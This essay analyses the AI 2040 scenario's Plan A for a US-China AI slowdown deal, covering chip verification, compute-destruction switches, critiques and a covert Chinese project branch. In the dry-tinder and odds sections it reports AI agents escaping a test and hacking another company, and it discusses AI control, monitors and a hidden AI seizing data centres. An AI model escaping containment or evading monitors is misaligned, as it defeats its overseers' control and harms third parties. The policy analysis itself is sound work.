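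AI 2040: Plan A holds the two sides to different standards. It assumes that the American government is wise, but other governments have to behave believably, which includes thwarting the Americans when that benefits them. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten that the team therefore worked hard to explain why China would sign the deal. Their answer is that China also fears losing control of AI and, because it is behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. The team did not have to justify Washington's signature in the same way, or explain why the next president would stay in the deal.

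### Scenario scrutiny

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once someone works out what carrying them out would involve. For example, the two goals in "Slow down for safety, but stay ahead of China" conflict once the writer fills in the dates. Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months, so this plan allows a slowdown of a few months at most, and he thinks that is nowhere near enough time to make superintelligence safe.

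Plan A carries a similar risk. Its first three principles are to buy time, publish AI research, and let other companies and countries catch up. If governments followed these for several years, the world would meanwhile build 10 or 100 times as much compute, and a race that broke out then would be faster than the one the deal had prevented. Anyone who assessed the deal only as of the day it was signed would miss this. Plan A adds a fourth principle, that the parties must be able to reverse the build-up, and much of the argument about the plan is over whether they could.

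The weakness of scenario scrutiny is that the people who wrote the plan usually also write the test. Tom Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, raised the problem of the extra compute while commenting on a draft. After publication, Kokotajlo said he might regret that nothing important happens in the story until China signs. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He considers this politically easier, and it would slow China anyway because Chinese developers build on American progress. The scenario's detail did help expose these problems, but partly by giving critics something specific to challenge.

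Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and hold war games, in which someone has the job of breaking the plan. His example is Japan's rehearsals for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one of them, the player commanding the American side hid his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because the Americans weren't supposed to know about the attack, but the real Americans did know. Someone writing a scenario plays every side, and can rule out an awkward move in the same way without anyone objecting.

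### What the two governments agree

The deal begins with control of AI chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design them, and only a few factories can make them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The two governments tell these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check. Chips already in use are harder to control, but most are in data centres the size of small cities, and the governments can trace many of the others through sales records. They then move nearly all chips, old and new, to licensed sites that both governments can inspect. The covert branch covers how much China could keep back.

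The inspectors need monitoring equipment that nobody has finished building. Alexander thinks it would take one to two years. The summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre, so money is not the obstacle. Time may be an obstacle, though. Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, much of the core work on inspection is behind schedule or has not begun, yet the story goes from prototypes to near-total accounting in about three years. While the two sides prepare, they stop large-scale AI research for about six months of 2029.

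When research restarts, the deal separates two kinds of data centre. Inference centres run finished models for customers, whose queries stay about as private as they are today. The links between their chips are too slow for efficient training. All training and research takes place in the other kind, under what AI 2040 calls total research transparency. Companies have to publish their code, methods and experiments, and monitors from both countries, and perhaps from others such as Singapore and Switzerland, check that the records are complete.

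Kokotajlo gives several reasons for publishing so much. Outside scientists could check whether a training method is dangerous, so the public would not depend on a small regulator that companies might capture. A company could not easily give a chatbot with 100 million users a hidden political agenda. Courts and legislatures could see what a president was doing with the government's AI. And no company could stay ahead by keeping its discoveries secret, which would remove much of the reason to race.

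*AI 2040* would keep the weights secret, limit all data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second, and copy that data to a public database. At that rate, a model the size of the one China steals in *AI 2027*, about 2.5 terabytes, would take 29 days to send. Alexander writes that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, but that would require either models a few hundred times larger or a tighter limit. The public copy probably matters more than the speed limit, because a thief would have to disguise the weights for a month in data that anyone could inspect.

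Publishing the research also helps anyone running a hidden project. AI 2040 compares full publication, which it proposes, with two stricter options. The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication. About 47% would leak if companies released only redacted reports but researchers could still come and go, much of it through what the researchers know. Confining the researchers would cut the leak to about 14%, but almost nobody outside could then judge whether the work was safe. The authors call these figures very rough, and they chose openness because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. If the figures are about right, full publication leaks only 20 percentage points more than redaction, which is a reasonable trade for letting the whole field check the work.

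The two countries set up a joint body, the Consortium, which raises the permitted level of AI step by step and decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. It tries to get most of the improvement from larger training runs and as little as possible from better algorithms, partly because inspectors can count chips, whereas a better algorithm can spread to a hidden project. Larger models of today's kind also tend to reason in text that people can read. More efficient designs may reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't interpret, which would make them harder to supervise.

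The last part of the deal is mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing, which returns both to roughly the compute they had before. New chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival government. In case either side distrusts these switches, AI 2040 suggests a cruder method, in which the United States builds its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. In a crisis, each could seize the other's sites, and each owner would destroy its own machines first to stop the other from using them.

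Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a related form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. In Plan A, the two governments agree on the means of sabotage beforehand and build it into the machines. Kokotajlo argues that frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that a switch is less likely to start a world war.

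### From 2027 to 2040

In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, but it changes little. In 2028 people still manage the AI systems that write their software, but the companies keep growing, and AI becomes the main issue in that year's presidential election. The unnamed winner makes the deal with China in 2029, and the inspection system is in place by 2030.

In the early 2030s the Consortium lets companies quickly train more capable models, raising the limit for both countries at the same time. By about 2035 AI systems match the best human professionals in practically every field and work faster and more cheaply. The Consortium then stops raising the limit. Alexander says safety at this stage rests mainly on control, which means keeping the systems where they can't escape even if they try. AI systems from rival companies monitor one another, and people investigate anything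 suspicious. The governments then use very large numbers of these systems to work out how to make a superintelligence trustworthy.

For most people this slowdown would be the fastest change in history. Economic output grows by about 85% in a year around 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The rest live well on a "citizen's dividend" paid out of the growth. The governments eventually limit growth to one doubling a year, partly because unequal growth could upset the balance between them. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If the two start level, the American economy is about nine times the size of China's after ten years, because the ratio between them rises by 25% a year.

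Around 2040 the governments judge their AI trustworthy and give it the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Elected and party leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The AI then builds superintelligence, though Alexander says this happens so soon only for the sake of the story. If the systems needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that time.

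The authors chose a period of about ten years because a longer wait adds risks. Arms-control deals break down. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the American-Russian limits on strategic weapons held for decades but expired in 2026. A hidden project also gains ground while everyone else waits. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, inspectors could not find every computer cluster capable of it.

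### Plans B, C, D and S

The alternatives to Plan A all branch off from the story at the 2028 election, where the candidates argue over what to do about AI. AI 2040 presents the options as a flowchart. The first question is whether the US should race China through the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Candidates who say yes, or who see no choice, end up with Plan D, C or B. The others look for a deal with China, which leads to Plan A or Plan S.

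The D in Plan D stands for "default" or "do nothing". The companies race as fast as they can, let AI systems run the research, and work with the government to put AI in charge of weapons and robot factories. Politicians would not have to do anything new. Kokotajlo says that until the summer of 2026, this was basically what the companies said they would do. He thinks people would most likely lose control of their AI on this path.

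Plan C, or "burn the lead", adds some regulation but keeps it light enough for the United States to stay ahead. It depends on a government willing to restrain its companies and on an accurate estimate of the lead, which the committee in *AI 2027* also needs.

Plan B lengthens that time by holding China back against its will. The measures range from strict export controls to cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects and, at the extreme, military strikes. The government therefore has to accept some risk of war, and in AI 2040's short story about Plan B, the two countries end up in conflict.

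In the stories of Plans B, C and D, the United States negotiates with China, but the talks fail because it won't let China verify that America is keeping its side, and China refuses a deal it can't check. The stories then end in a race. Plan A differs from the others in one concession, which is that Chinese inspectors would have to see inside American data centres. The decision to allow this is America's, and AI 2040 assumes in Plan A that America is wise enough to make it.

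Under Plan S ("shut it all down"), the two countries ban large-scale AI research. AI 2040 expects large parts of the public to demand this, since many people already dislike AI. Inspectors could enforce the ban by counting and visiting computers without looking at anyone's algorithms, which makes Plan S simpler to check than Plan A. But AI 2040 warns that the ban could end badly. Talks about restarting could drag on for years while a hidden project slowly improves its algorithms, and a project too small to matter in Plan A could overtake a world that had stopped. In the scenario, chip factories also keep expanding slowly during the ban, so a race after its collapse would start with more compute than before.

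The flowchart leaves out other possibilities. Kokotajlo mentions that the United States could slow down alone and hope that China follows. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why a frightened government wouldn't just take over the AI companies, since that promise would be easier to explain to voters than a treaty. This is a good question, especially since *AI 2027*, by the same team, has China nationalise its AI research.

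### The politics the plan assumes

Friedman, who objects that the story assumes the political change it needs, also argues that even if both countries fear uncontrolled AI, that doesn't settle which one keeps the technological lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better monitoring can't help if no terms are acceptable to both sides.

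Kokotajlo argues that the United States has an interest in the deal because a lead in AI is dangerous to the country that has it. A government can be fairly sure that its nuclear weapons won't turn on it, and a president can't use them to become a dictator at home. He thinks neither is true of superintelligence. If American leaders agreed with him, they would lose much less by giving up the lead than Friedman supposes, and acceptable terms would exist. But this makes the deal depend on what the leaders believe, and Friedman complains that AI 2040 treats disagreement as ignorance that events will correct. Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control.

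Friedman also argues that the plan gives each country the other's strengths. In it, the American government suddenly directs private companies and construction as the Chinese government does, despite Congress, the courts and the states, while the Chinese government becomes as open to auditors as an American institution. Publishing the research would give officials outside expert advice, but not the legal power to act on it. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, and treat something like Plan A as a distant possibility.

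Kokotajlo's position is closer to this than the story suggests. He expects governments to muddle through, and argues that planning improves their chances even when no plan survives. He compares Plan A in practice to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials of the two hostile states were in constant contact while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. He has also changed his mind about regulating at home first, which brings his position closer still.

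Friedman's objection applies most strongly to the years after the treaty is signed. AI 2040 tries to give China realistic motives, so the story can be used to test whether China would gain by cheating. But it can't show whether the United States would keep its word, because America makes only good choices throughout, even though it would hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, before the story ends. A fairer test of how long the treaty would last would give America realistic motives too, at least once the treaty was in force.

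### Dry tinder

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson accepts the basic logic of slowing down but thinks the plan could make a failure much worse. He compares it to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. From about 2030, the deal holds back algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal fails, all that compute becomes available for an intelligence explosion.

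If each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion *k* times faster, then an explosion that would have taken a time *T*₀ in 2030 takes

$$T = \frac{T_0}{k^{\log_{10} C}}$$

when there is *C* times as much compute. Davidson takes *k* to be about 5, which he attributes to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo gave a figure of about 3 when he answered the objection on Lawfare. The gap matters because the factor applies four times by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would shorten as follows.

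| Deal fails in | Compute compared with 2030 | Duration if *k* = 5 | Duration if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Even by Kokotajlo's figure, a government in 2040 would have less than a week to notice a violation, agree on what it meant and respond. The danger is greater because a government that broke the deal could immediately start using algorithmic techniques that companies had published before the Consortium banned them.

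Both men therefore think the ability to destroy compute is important, but Davidson doubts it would work. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, particularly if the cheating side had millions of expert AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Destroying the machines could also take too long if their owner had disabled the switches or flown in troops to defend them. Once a third power such as Europe caught up, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's data centres.

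He worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's compute would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, but here the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a rival that broke the deal. If the United States broke it and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return, and the Americans might already have copied their best model elsewhere. To keep the United States from soon rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by the 2030s make up most of the economy. Friedman fears the opposite, that governments would strike too early, because one that expects to lose such exposed assets has a reason to act first. Both could be right, because a leader facing a false alarm in a tense week is under different pressures from one facing a real violation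 in a calm week.

Kokotajlo replies that the mechanism is a fail-safe. He says Plan A could go ahead without it at greater risk, and that governments would use it only in an extreme crisis, when they feared that the other side was about to get superintelligence and attack. This answers the charge that the switches are reckless better than it answers Davidson's objection that the crisis may not look extreme until it is over. Davidson proposes letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would remove the delay, but an AI error could then wreck most of the world economy.

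Davidson leans towards reversing the plan: stop building chips and data centres, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal failed, there would then be less hardware available for a sudden surge in AI progress. Changing course would also be easier, since a government can add data centres later but will be very reluctant to demolish existing ones. The drawbacks are that better algorithms, unlike chips, leak to hidden projects, and that the resulting systems may be harder to understand. Plan A defends growth in compute with such leaks in mind, though it also suggests that somebody write a version that limits that growth. Davidson doesn't claim to know which approach is safer, but he makes a strong case for starting with the one that is easier to undo.

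### The authors' odds

Friedman puts the chance that Plan A happens at 3–15%, slightly lower than the 5–20% that *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo had put it at 15%, but by his interview with Lawfare, recorded on 3 August 2026, he had raised this to 18% and cut Plan D from 30% to 20%. The host read out these figures and he did not dispute them. He changed them because of an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. He was also encouraged when about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI down, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. His new estimates leave 62% for everything other than Plans A and D.

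If the risk is constant, the project's 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years amounts to about 6.3% a year, or 73% over twenty years. This supports the authors' view that the parties shouldn't take their time.

Kokotajlo also cites a chance of about 15% that Plan A ends in total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. But the 15% is hard to reconcile with the 48% chance of failure. Even if every catastrophe came from a failed deal, at most 31% of failed deals could end in one (0.15/0.48). Kokotajlo thinks that today's race will more likely than not end with people losing control of AI. If half of all failed deals ended in catastrophe, they alone would bring the total to 24%. The estimates may define failure and catastrophe differently, and many impaired deals might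 recover. Otherwise, the 15% estimate implies that a race after Plan A fails would be safer than a race today, while Davidson argues that it would be more dangerous.

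## The branch in which China runs a covert project

Plan A could fail if China signed the agreement and cheated, and the AI Futures Project explores this possibility in a branch of *AI 2040*. In that branch, China's covert project fails, mainly because it has too few chips. *AI 2040* concludes that a Chinese government that thought this through beforehand would not try. Whether that is right depends on how many chips China could hide and how much a shortage of chips slows research. It also depends on what China wants from the agreement, which is harder to quantify.

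### From signing to failure

In the *AI 2040* supplement on covert projects, China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, when foreign inspectors don't yet have any right to count them. This leaves the hidden project with about 500,000 H100e in this branch, according to an author's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement. The whole world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and about half of those are used for AI research and development.

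China then signs the agreement. Once the inspection system is running in 2030, new chips go only to licensed sites, so the hidden project can't easily grow and has to rely on the chips it kept back.

The project's one great advantage is that its researchers can read the algorithms that companies publish under Plan A. But they can't download the weights, so they have to train their own models with a tiny fraction of the compute.

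The covert project takes a long time to build advanced AI. One commenter read the branch as implying that the project reaches AI better than the top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The author who replied defended the slow pace and did not correct the dates. The declared companies reach the first level by about 2035, eight years before the covert project, and superintelligence in 2040, four years before it.

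More probably, the project never gets that far, because the author thought it very likely that someone would detect a project of this size. By 2040 in the scenario, people are very confident that there is no covert project, because they have lie detectors and can audit AI systems without exposing private data. Lie detectors would presumably help because inspectors could question the many officials and engineers who would know about the project.

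2040 is not quite consistent about how much the plan depends on lie detectors. When another commenter asked about this, the reply was that little depended on them, and that the chance of having such devices was about two in three in a world that had paused at expert-level AI. But if 2040 is confident of catching the project partly because of lie detectors, they do matter, and there is about a one in three chance that the governments will have to manage without them. 2040 would still expect the project to be caught in that case, but with less confidence.

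### How many chips China could hide

Published estimates of hidden compute range from about 200,000 to 3 million H100e. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

The supplement gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could divert, assuming that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China runs a competent diversion effort. If the interval is a central one, there is a 10% chance that China could take more than 1.4%. The estimate covers only what China could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, so American officials might still see signs of diversion, argue about them for months and be unable to prove anything.

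A commenter reported the supplement's median as 1.5 million H100e, three times the stock in the branch. An author replied that this figure does not yet allow for detection, which may explain part of the gap. The rest may come from the world total, though this is a guess. An estimate with a range as wide as 0.1% to 1.4% usually has its median near the geometric mean of the two ends, which is about 0.37%. The figure of 1.5 million is 0.37% of about 400 million, a believable world total for a deal that starts a year or so after the beginning of 2029.

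Alexander's figure of 1.5% for untraced chips is also ambiguous, because at one point in Astral Codex Ten he says China hid 1.5% of "their compute". 1.5% of the world's chips would be close to the top of the supplement's range, while 1.5% of China's would be about a tenth as many. The table assumes a world total of 200 million H100e throughout, with China holding a tenth of it, as in *AI 2027*.

| Estimate | Who gives it | Share of world compute | H100e |
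|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% interval | Authors | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Untraced chips, if 1.5% of China's | Alexander | 0.15% | 300,000 |
| Stock in the branch | Authors | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median before detection | Authors, as a commenter reports it | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Top of the 80% interval | Authors | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Untraced chips, if 1.5% of the world's | Alexander | 1.5% | 3 million |

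*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1% would be 2 million H100e, but those chips are scattered around the world, and most of their owners don't want to build a secret superintelligence.

These shares look small because they are shares of the world's compute. If China has 20 million H100e, the branch has it hiding 2.5% of its own chips. The top of the range, 1.4% of the world's compute, would require it to hide 14% of them, or about one in seven, which seems hard to do when inspectors have the manufacturers' sales records.

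On the other hand, 500,000 is a plausible assumption. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Those chips will be old by 2029, and many are presumably used by companies that would notice if they vanished. Still, smuggling on this scale shows that large numbers of chips can enter China against the American government's wishes.

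Members of the writing team say they had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain. The figure of 500,000 is therefore one choice from a wide range, and it affects how the story ends.

### Why one year's work could take fourteen

The commenter who worked out the dates was baffled that a hidden team would need more than ten years to do the last year's work on superintelligence. Without a deal, companies in *AI 2040* build superintelligence in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement, or in 2031, by the commenter's reading of the branch in which they race. The inspection system is ready in 2030, so the world stops about a year short of superintelligence, and nearly all the research done after that is public.

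The author's answer was compute. In the race, about 100 million H100e would be working on AI research, and the hidden project has half a million, so the ratio is 200 to 1. How much this slows the project depends on how strongly the speed of research responds to compute. If the racing companies would need *W* years to finish, and they have *R* times as much compute as the hidden project, then the project needs

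$$T = W \times R^{\alpha}$$

years, where *α* measures the strength of the response. If progress is proportional to compute, *α* is 1 and one year's work takes 200 years. If progress follows the square root of compute, *α* is 0.5 and the same work takes about 14 years, which would be 2044.

This is an illustration and not the authors' model, which combines a model of AI progress with a model of hidden sites. The match with the commenter's date may therefore be luck. But an exponent of 0.5 is reasonable to try, because it makes progress about 3.2 times faster for every tenfold increase in compute, close to Kokotajlo's figure of three in the argument over dry tinder. Davidson's figure of five corresponds to an *α* of about 0.7. Kokotajlo and Davidson were both considering a world with more compute, and neither claimed that the rule would hold for a project with far less.

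The next table applies these rules to different hidden stocks, with one year of work left.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Ratio *R* | Years if square root | Years if fivefold per tenfold | Years if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 500 | 22 | 77 | 500 |
| 500,000 | 200 | 14 | 41 | 200 |
| 1.5 million | 67 | 8 | 19 | 67 |
| 2.8 million | 36 | 6 | 12 | 36 |

A project that starts in 2030 has ten years before the declared companies finish. With 500,000 H100e, it is too slow under every rule. With 1.5 million, it finishes in 2038 under the square-root rule, two years before everyone else. The estimated interval for the project's compute includes both stocks, so on Kokotajlo's view of how much compute matters, the branch could have ended with China winning. If Davidson is right, the hidden project loses even with the largest stock in the interval. His higher figure for how much compute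 matters makes a hidden project less dangerous, although it also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous.

The commenter also thought that China would refuse to freeze its models a year behind America's and would insist on parity. That is probably true, and Plan A is meant to let China catch up. But parity would help the hidden team less than it seems, because the team would know what the best companies know but have only half a per cent of the compute those companies would have used to finish building AGI.

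### Leaked algorithms and worn-out chips

The simple formula leaves out the algorithms that covert projects would pick up from published research, which are estimated to account for about 67% of all algorithmic progress. The Consortium tries to limit that progress.

Suppose that, despite the Consortium, the declared companies' algorithms become ten times more efficient during the 2030s. If the hidden team gets 67% of that improvement, measured in powers of ten, its own algorithms become 10^0.67, or about 4.7, times more efficient. Its 500,000 H100e can then do the work of 2.3 million. If it had the whole gain from the first day, the square-root rule would cut its time from 14 years to six and a half. The gain would arrive gradually, so the actual time would be between those two figures. Redacted reports, which would leak an estimated 47% of the improvement, would only raise the lower figure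 to about eight years.

Much therefore depends on whether regulators can slow algorithmic progress. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that they can, and gives a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a way to make its model smoother to use, and academics notice that the model also seems cleverer. The American regulator has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined out of concern that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, several other companies have copied the method. The commenter thinks such regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most. According to another comment, Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators, because publishing research would not discourage companies enough by itself.

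Another commenter believes that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that the improvements help only those with a great deal of compute. If so, the hidden team could read about most advances but gain little from them, and the 67% would greatly overstate the help it gets. Researchers could test this now by training small models with methods developed for large ones. This would be worthwhile because the answer could change the project's estimated timeline by years.

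The more worrying possibility is that somebody finds a far more efficient way for machines to learn. One commenter assumes that a human brain performs about a quadrillion operations a second, which a single H100 can roughly match. On that assumption, the hidden project already has enough hardware to run half a million minds and lacks only the software. Plan A relies partly on nobody discovering such software before 2040, or on the Consortium foreseeing the discovery and preventing its publication.

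Chips also wear out. One commenter understood that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and didn't recall the supplement addressing this. A milder assumption is that half of them fail every five years and China can't replace them. Under the square-root rule, the project with 1.5 million H100e then needs 12 years instead of eight and finishes in 2042, after the declared companies do. The project with 500,000 needs more than 50 years. If chips wear out anywhere near this fast, a hidden project would have to keep diverting new ones, and each diversion would give inspectors another chance to notice.

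Stealing weights would help the project most. By the commenter's dates, the project takes about 13 years to reach expert-level AI and only one more to reach superintelligence. If it stole an expert-level model from a declared company in 2035, it would skip eight years and could have superintelligence in about 2036. The paper accepts that leaked weights would greatly accelerate covert projects, but not that this would necessarily be fatal. The limit on data leaving research centres may therefore protect the agreement more than the search for missing chips.

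### The start and end dates

In the formula, the time a hidden project needs is proportional to *W*, the work left when the others stop. If the governments had waited until the companies were three months from superintelligence, the project with 500,000 H100e would need three and a half years under the square-root rule and would win easily. If the companies had been stopped when they were two years from superintelligence, the project would need 28 years.

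One author makes the same point without the arithmetic. He considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal starts deep into the intelligence explosion. In the story, it starts a year before AI can take over the programming at AI companies. He thinks that timing looks very good, though he would prefer to start even earlier. His view is a strong reason to negotiate before a crisis. Unfortunately, he also expects political will to grow as AI has larger effects on the world, so waiting makes the deal easier to sign but harder to enforce.

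The estimate of how much China could hide also depends on timing, because it assumes that diversion starts only a year before the deal. A government that expected an agreement in 2029 could start in 2027. Open debate about Plan A warns China that a deal may be coming, but it also gives American intelligence a reason to start counting chips.

The end date matters because Plan A isn't supposed to have a fixed one. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that the pause may continue indefinitely if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. But a hidden project that would finish in 2044 is harmless only if the others finish first, or find it. Without good detection, the governments could reach the early 2040s with their safety research incomplete and have to choose between building a superintelligence they don't trust and possibly letting a secret project build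 one. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, a hidden AI would need "somewhere north of a decade" to cause an intelligence explosion and give China a decisive advantage.

### Is the chance of success under 10%?

The paper's claim that the project has less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and moving fast enough is fairly modest. If the project had a 30% chance of escaping detection, and a one in three chance of being fast enough if it did, its chance of success would be 10%.

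The 30% comes from a commenter on the announcement who thinks it over 70% likely that espionage would uncover a covert project. He had in mind a stricter agreement, in which the powers also dismantle the chip industry, and he didn't say how long the spies would have. If they have ten years and are equally likely to uncover the project in each year, their chance is about 11% a year. A project that needs 14 years then has an 18% chance of staying hidden until it finishes, while one that needs six and a half has a 46% chance.

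A faster project therefore gives spies less time to detect it. If the paper underestimates how quickly a small project can move, it probably also underestimates the project's chance of staying hidden. On these numbers, the chance of success stays under 10% only if the chance that the project takes six and a half years or less is below about 22%. That seems plausible for a project with 500,000 H100e, but is less certain for one with 1.5 million.

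The project's physical size would make it easier for inspectors to detect. Half a million actual H100s, at 700 watts each, would draw about 350 megawatts before cooling. Chips made in 2029 should need less power for the same work, but the project would still need a substantial supply of electricity, and a staff, for over a decade. Past weapons programmes are a better guide than intuition to how long a government could keep such a project secret.

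Cheating could also take place inside the declared data centres. A commenter quotes the plan's target for them as 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute. This allows 0.1% to go unverified, and Davidson expects the world's compute to grow about a hundredfold by 2033. If it grew that much from 200 million H100e, 0.1% of the new total would be 20 million H100e, or forty times the hidden stock in the branch. The target would have to get stricter every year to keep the unverified amount constant. The same commenter complains that the plan has no comparable figures for covert research carried out through the monitored channels, which is possible by the plan's own account.

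Even a project that finished in time might not win. An author argues in the thread that a covert project with 100,000 chips would give little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, because the declared world would have so much AI. The commenter whose argument relies on espionage thinks this abundance would help the covert project. A hidden AI that was smarter than all the others could help its owners take over a few per cent of the huge declared data centres, and then use existing robots and drones. In a poorer world, it would first have to build factories that anyone could see. He has a point about the robots, but Plan A also has billions of expert-level AI systems, some of which would be looking for this kind of theft.

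### Whether cheating would pay

China might attempt a covert project even if its chance of success were under 10%. If every attempt either wins or gets caught, cheating with a 10% chance breaks even when the benefit of winning is nine times the harm of getting caught. At 5%, the benefit would have to be 19 times the harm. Leaders who believe that the first superintelligence will determine who runs the world could easily value winning that highly. Some failures would also do China little harm, since a project that finishes too late but goes undetected would leave it with outdated chips and no penalty.

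Plan A therefore depends on China facing a severe penalty if it is caught. The penalty may be severe enough, because the United States could destroy China's newer data centres, which by the mid-2030s would be supporting a large part of the Chinese economy. But Davidson's doubt about whether a government would use this power applies even more here, because a few hundred thousand hidden chips are a much smaller provocation than an open race. China might expect a protest and some new inspections.

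A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog says that slowing America could be a goal in itself. That is a good reason for China to sign an agreement, but a weaker reason to cheat on it. China would get the same slowdown by complying, and a secret project would put that slowdown at risk because the Americans would probably resume the race if they found out. A government that cared mainly about holding America back would therefore have more to lose from a secret project than one that cared only about winning.

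Insurance seems a more convincing motive. The paper gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. A Chinese leader who shared that view, or who suspected the Americans of holding back chips, might want a team that could move quickly if the agreement collapsed. Such a team wouldn't need to reach superintelligence in secret, so its low chance of doing so would not deter anyone. It could also be much smaller than the project in the branch, and harder to find.

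In the same set of comments, someone restates Plan A as a bet. The United States gives up some of its lead to gain several years of safety research, knowing that China will cheat at the margins and eventually leave, and hopes that this is still better than the alternative. This fairly describes what the plan could survive. In the branch, the plan faces a rival that seeks outright victory, but more limited cheating might be both more likely and easier to tolerate.

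The commenters under the main announcement also disagreed about whether fear of AI would stop governments from cheating. The one who trusts in espionage argued that countries frightened enough to sign such a deal would be too frightened to secretly build the AI it prohibits. Another replied that frightened governments would only agree on a lower limit, and each could still gain an advantage by going slightly above it. The first commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. The argument about limits seems right for small violations but is less persuasive for superintelligence, since a leader who expects to lose control of it has no advantage to gain.

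A related worry is that both governments might learn of an algorithm so efficient that each could run a superintelligence without the other knowing. Keeping the agreement would then take much more conviction than signing it, which only requires each government to prefer a world in which both hold back. Each would have to refuse to run the system while knowing that the other might already be running it.

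It also matters who in China makes the decision. One commenter objects that *AI 2040* separates the interests of the president, Congress and the companies on the American side but mostly treats China as a single actor. The commenter argues that China's leaders might lose power at home in a world of published research and very rich citizens, even if the country as a whole gained. Another replies that the leaders' alternative is to lose the race to America, after which they could lose their power or their lives. Neither argument is directly about the covert branch, but both bear on it, because leaders who sign reluctantly to avoid something worse are the most likely to keep a covert project in reserve.

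This whole argument also applies to the United States, which has more chips than China and would also have to trust its rival for a decade. The covert project is Chinese because America makes only good choices in the story. A Chinese planner reading it would want to see a branch in which America cheats.

### A stricter agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that resembles Plan S. Its rule on locating chips is much stricter than any the covert branch depends on. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The hidden project in *AI 2040* would have about 31,000 times that much computing power. A commenter on the announcement notes that the draft also restricts chip manufacturing at 28 nanometres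 and below, which covers all modern AI chips.

Inspectors under both agreements would begin with declarations, sales records and visits, but under a halt they would not need to see anyone's algorithms. No new AI chips would be leaving the factories either, so there would be none to divert. The low limit makes sense because better algorithms could one day let a small cluster do what takes a large one today.

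The drawback, as with Plan S, is that a covert project no longer has to get ahead of any other project. *AI 2040* gives the example of a world that had destroyed its chip industry. By 2040, a covert project with perhaps 100,000 chips has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient than in 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research and a few more from superintelligence. Under Plan A, the same project would be at least four years behind the declared companies.

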